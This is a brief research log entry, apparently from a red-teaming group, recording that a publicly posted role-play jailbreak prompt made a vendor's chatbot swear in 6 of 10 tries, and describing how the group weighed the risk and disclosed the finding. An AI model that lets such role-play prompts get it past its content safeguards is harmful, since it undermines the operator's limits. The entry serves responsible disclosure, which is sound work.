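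> 9 September 2026, second researcher. A published role-play prompt made vendor A's chatbot swear in 6 of 10 attempts. The version and settings are attached. We rated the risk low because the output harms nobody and the prompt is already on a public website. We told A through its feedback form and don't need a reply. We will include the result in our next paper, with a link to the prompt. We considered waiting for a fix but decided against it because waiting would protect no one. We will open a full record if the prompt also produces dangerous instructions or works on a connected assistant.

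A colleague should read the entry before the group publishes, mainly to challenge the word "low". The group doesn't have to keep following the case. CERT/CC has found that many vendors welcome a report even if the reporter stops participating right after sending it.
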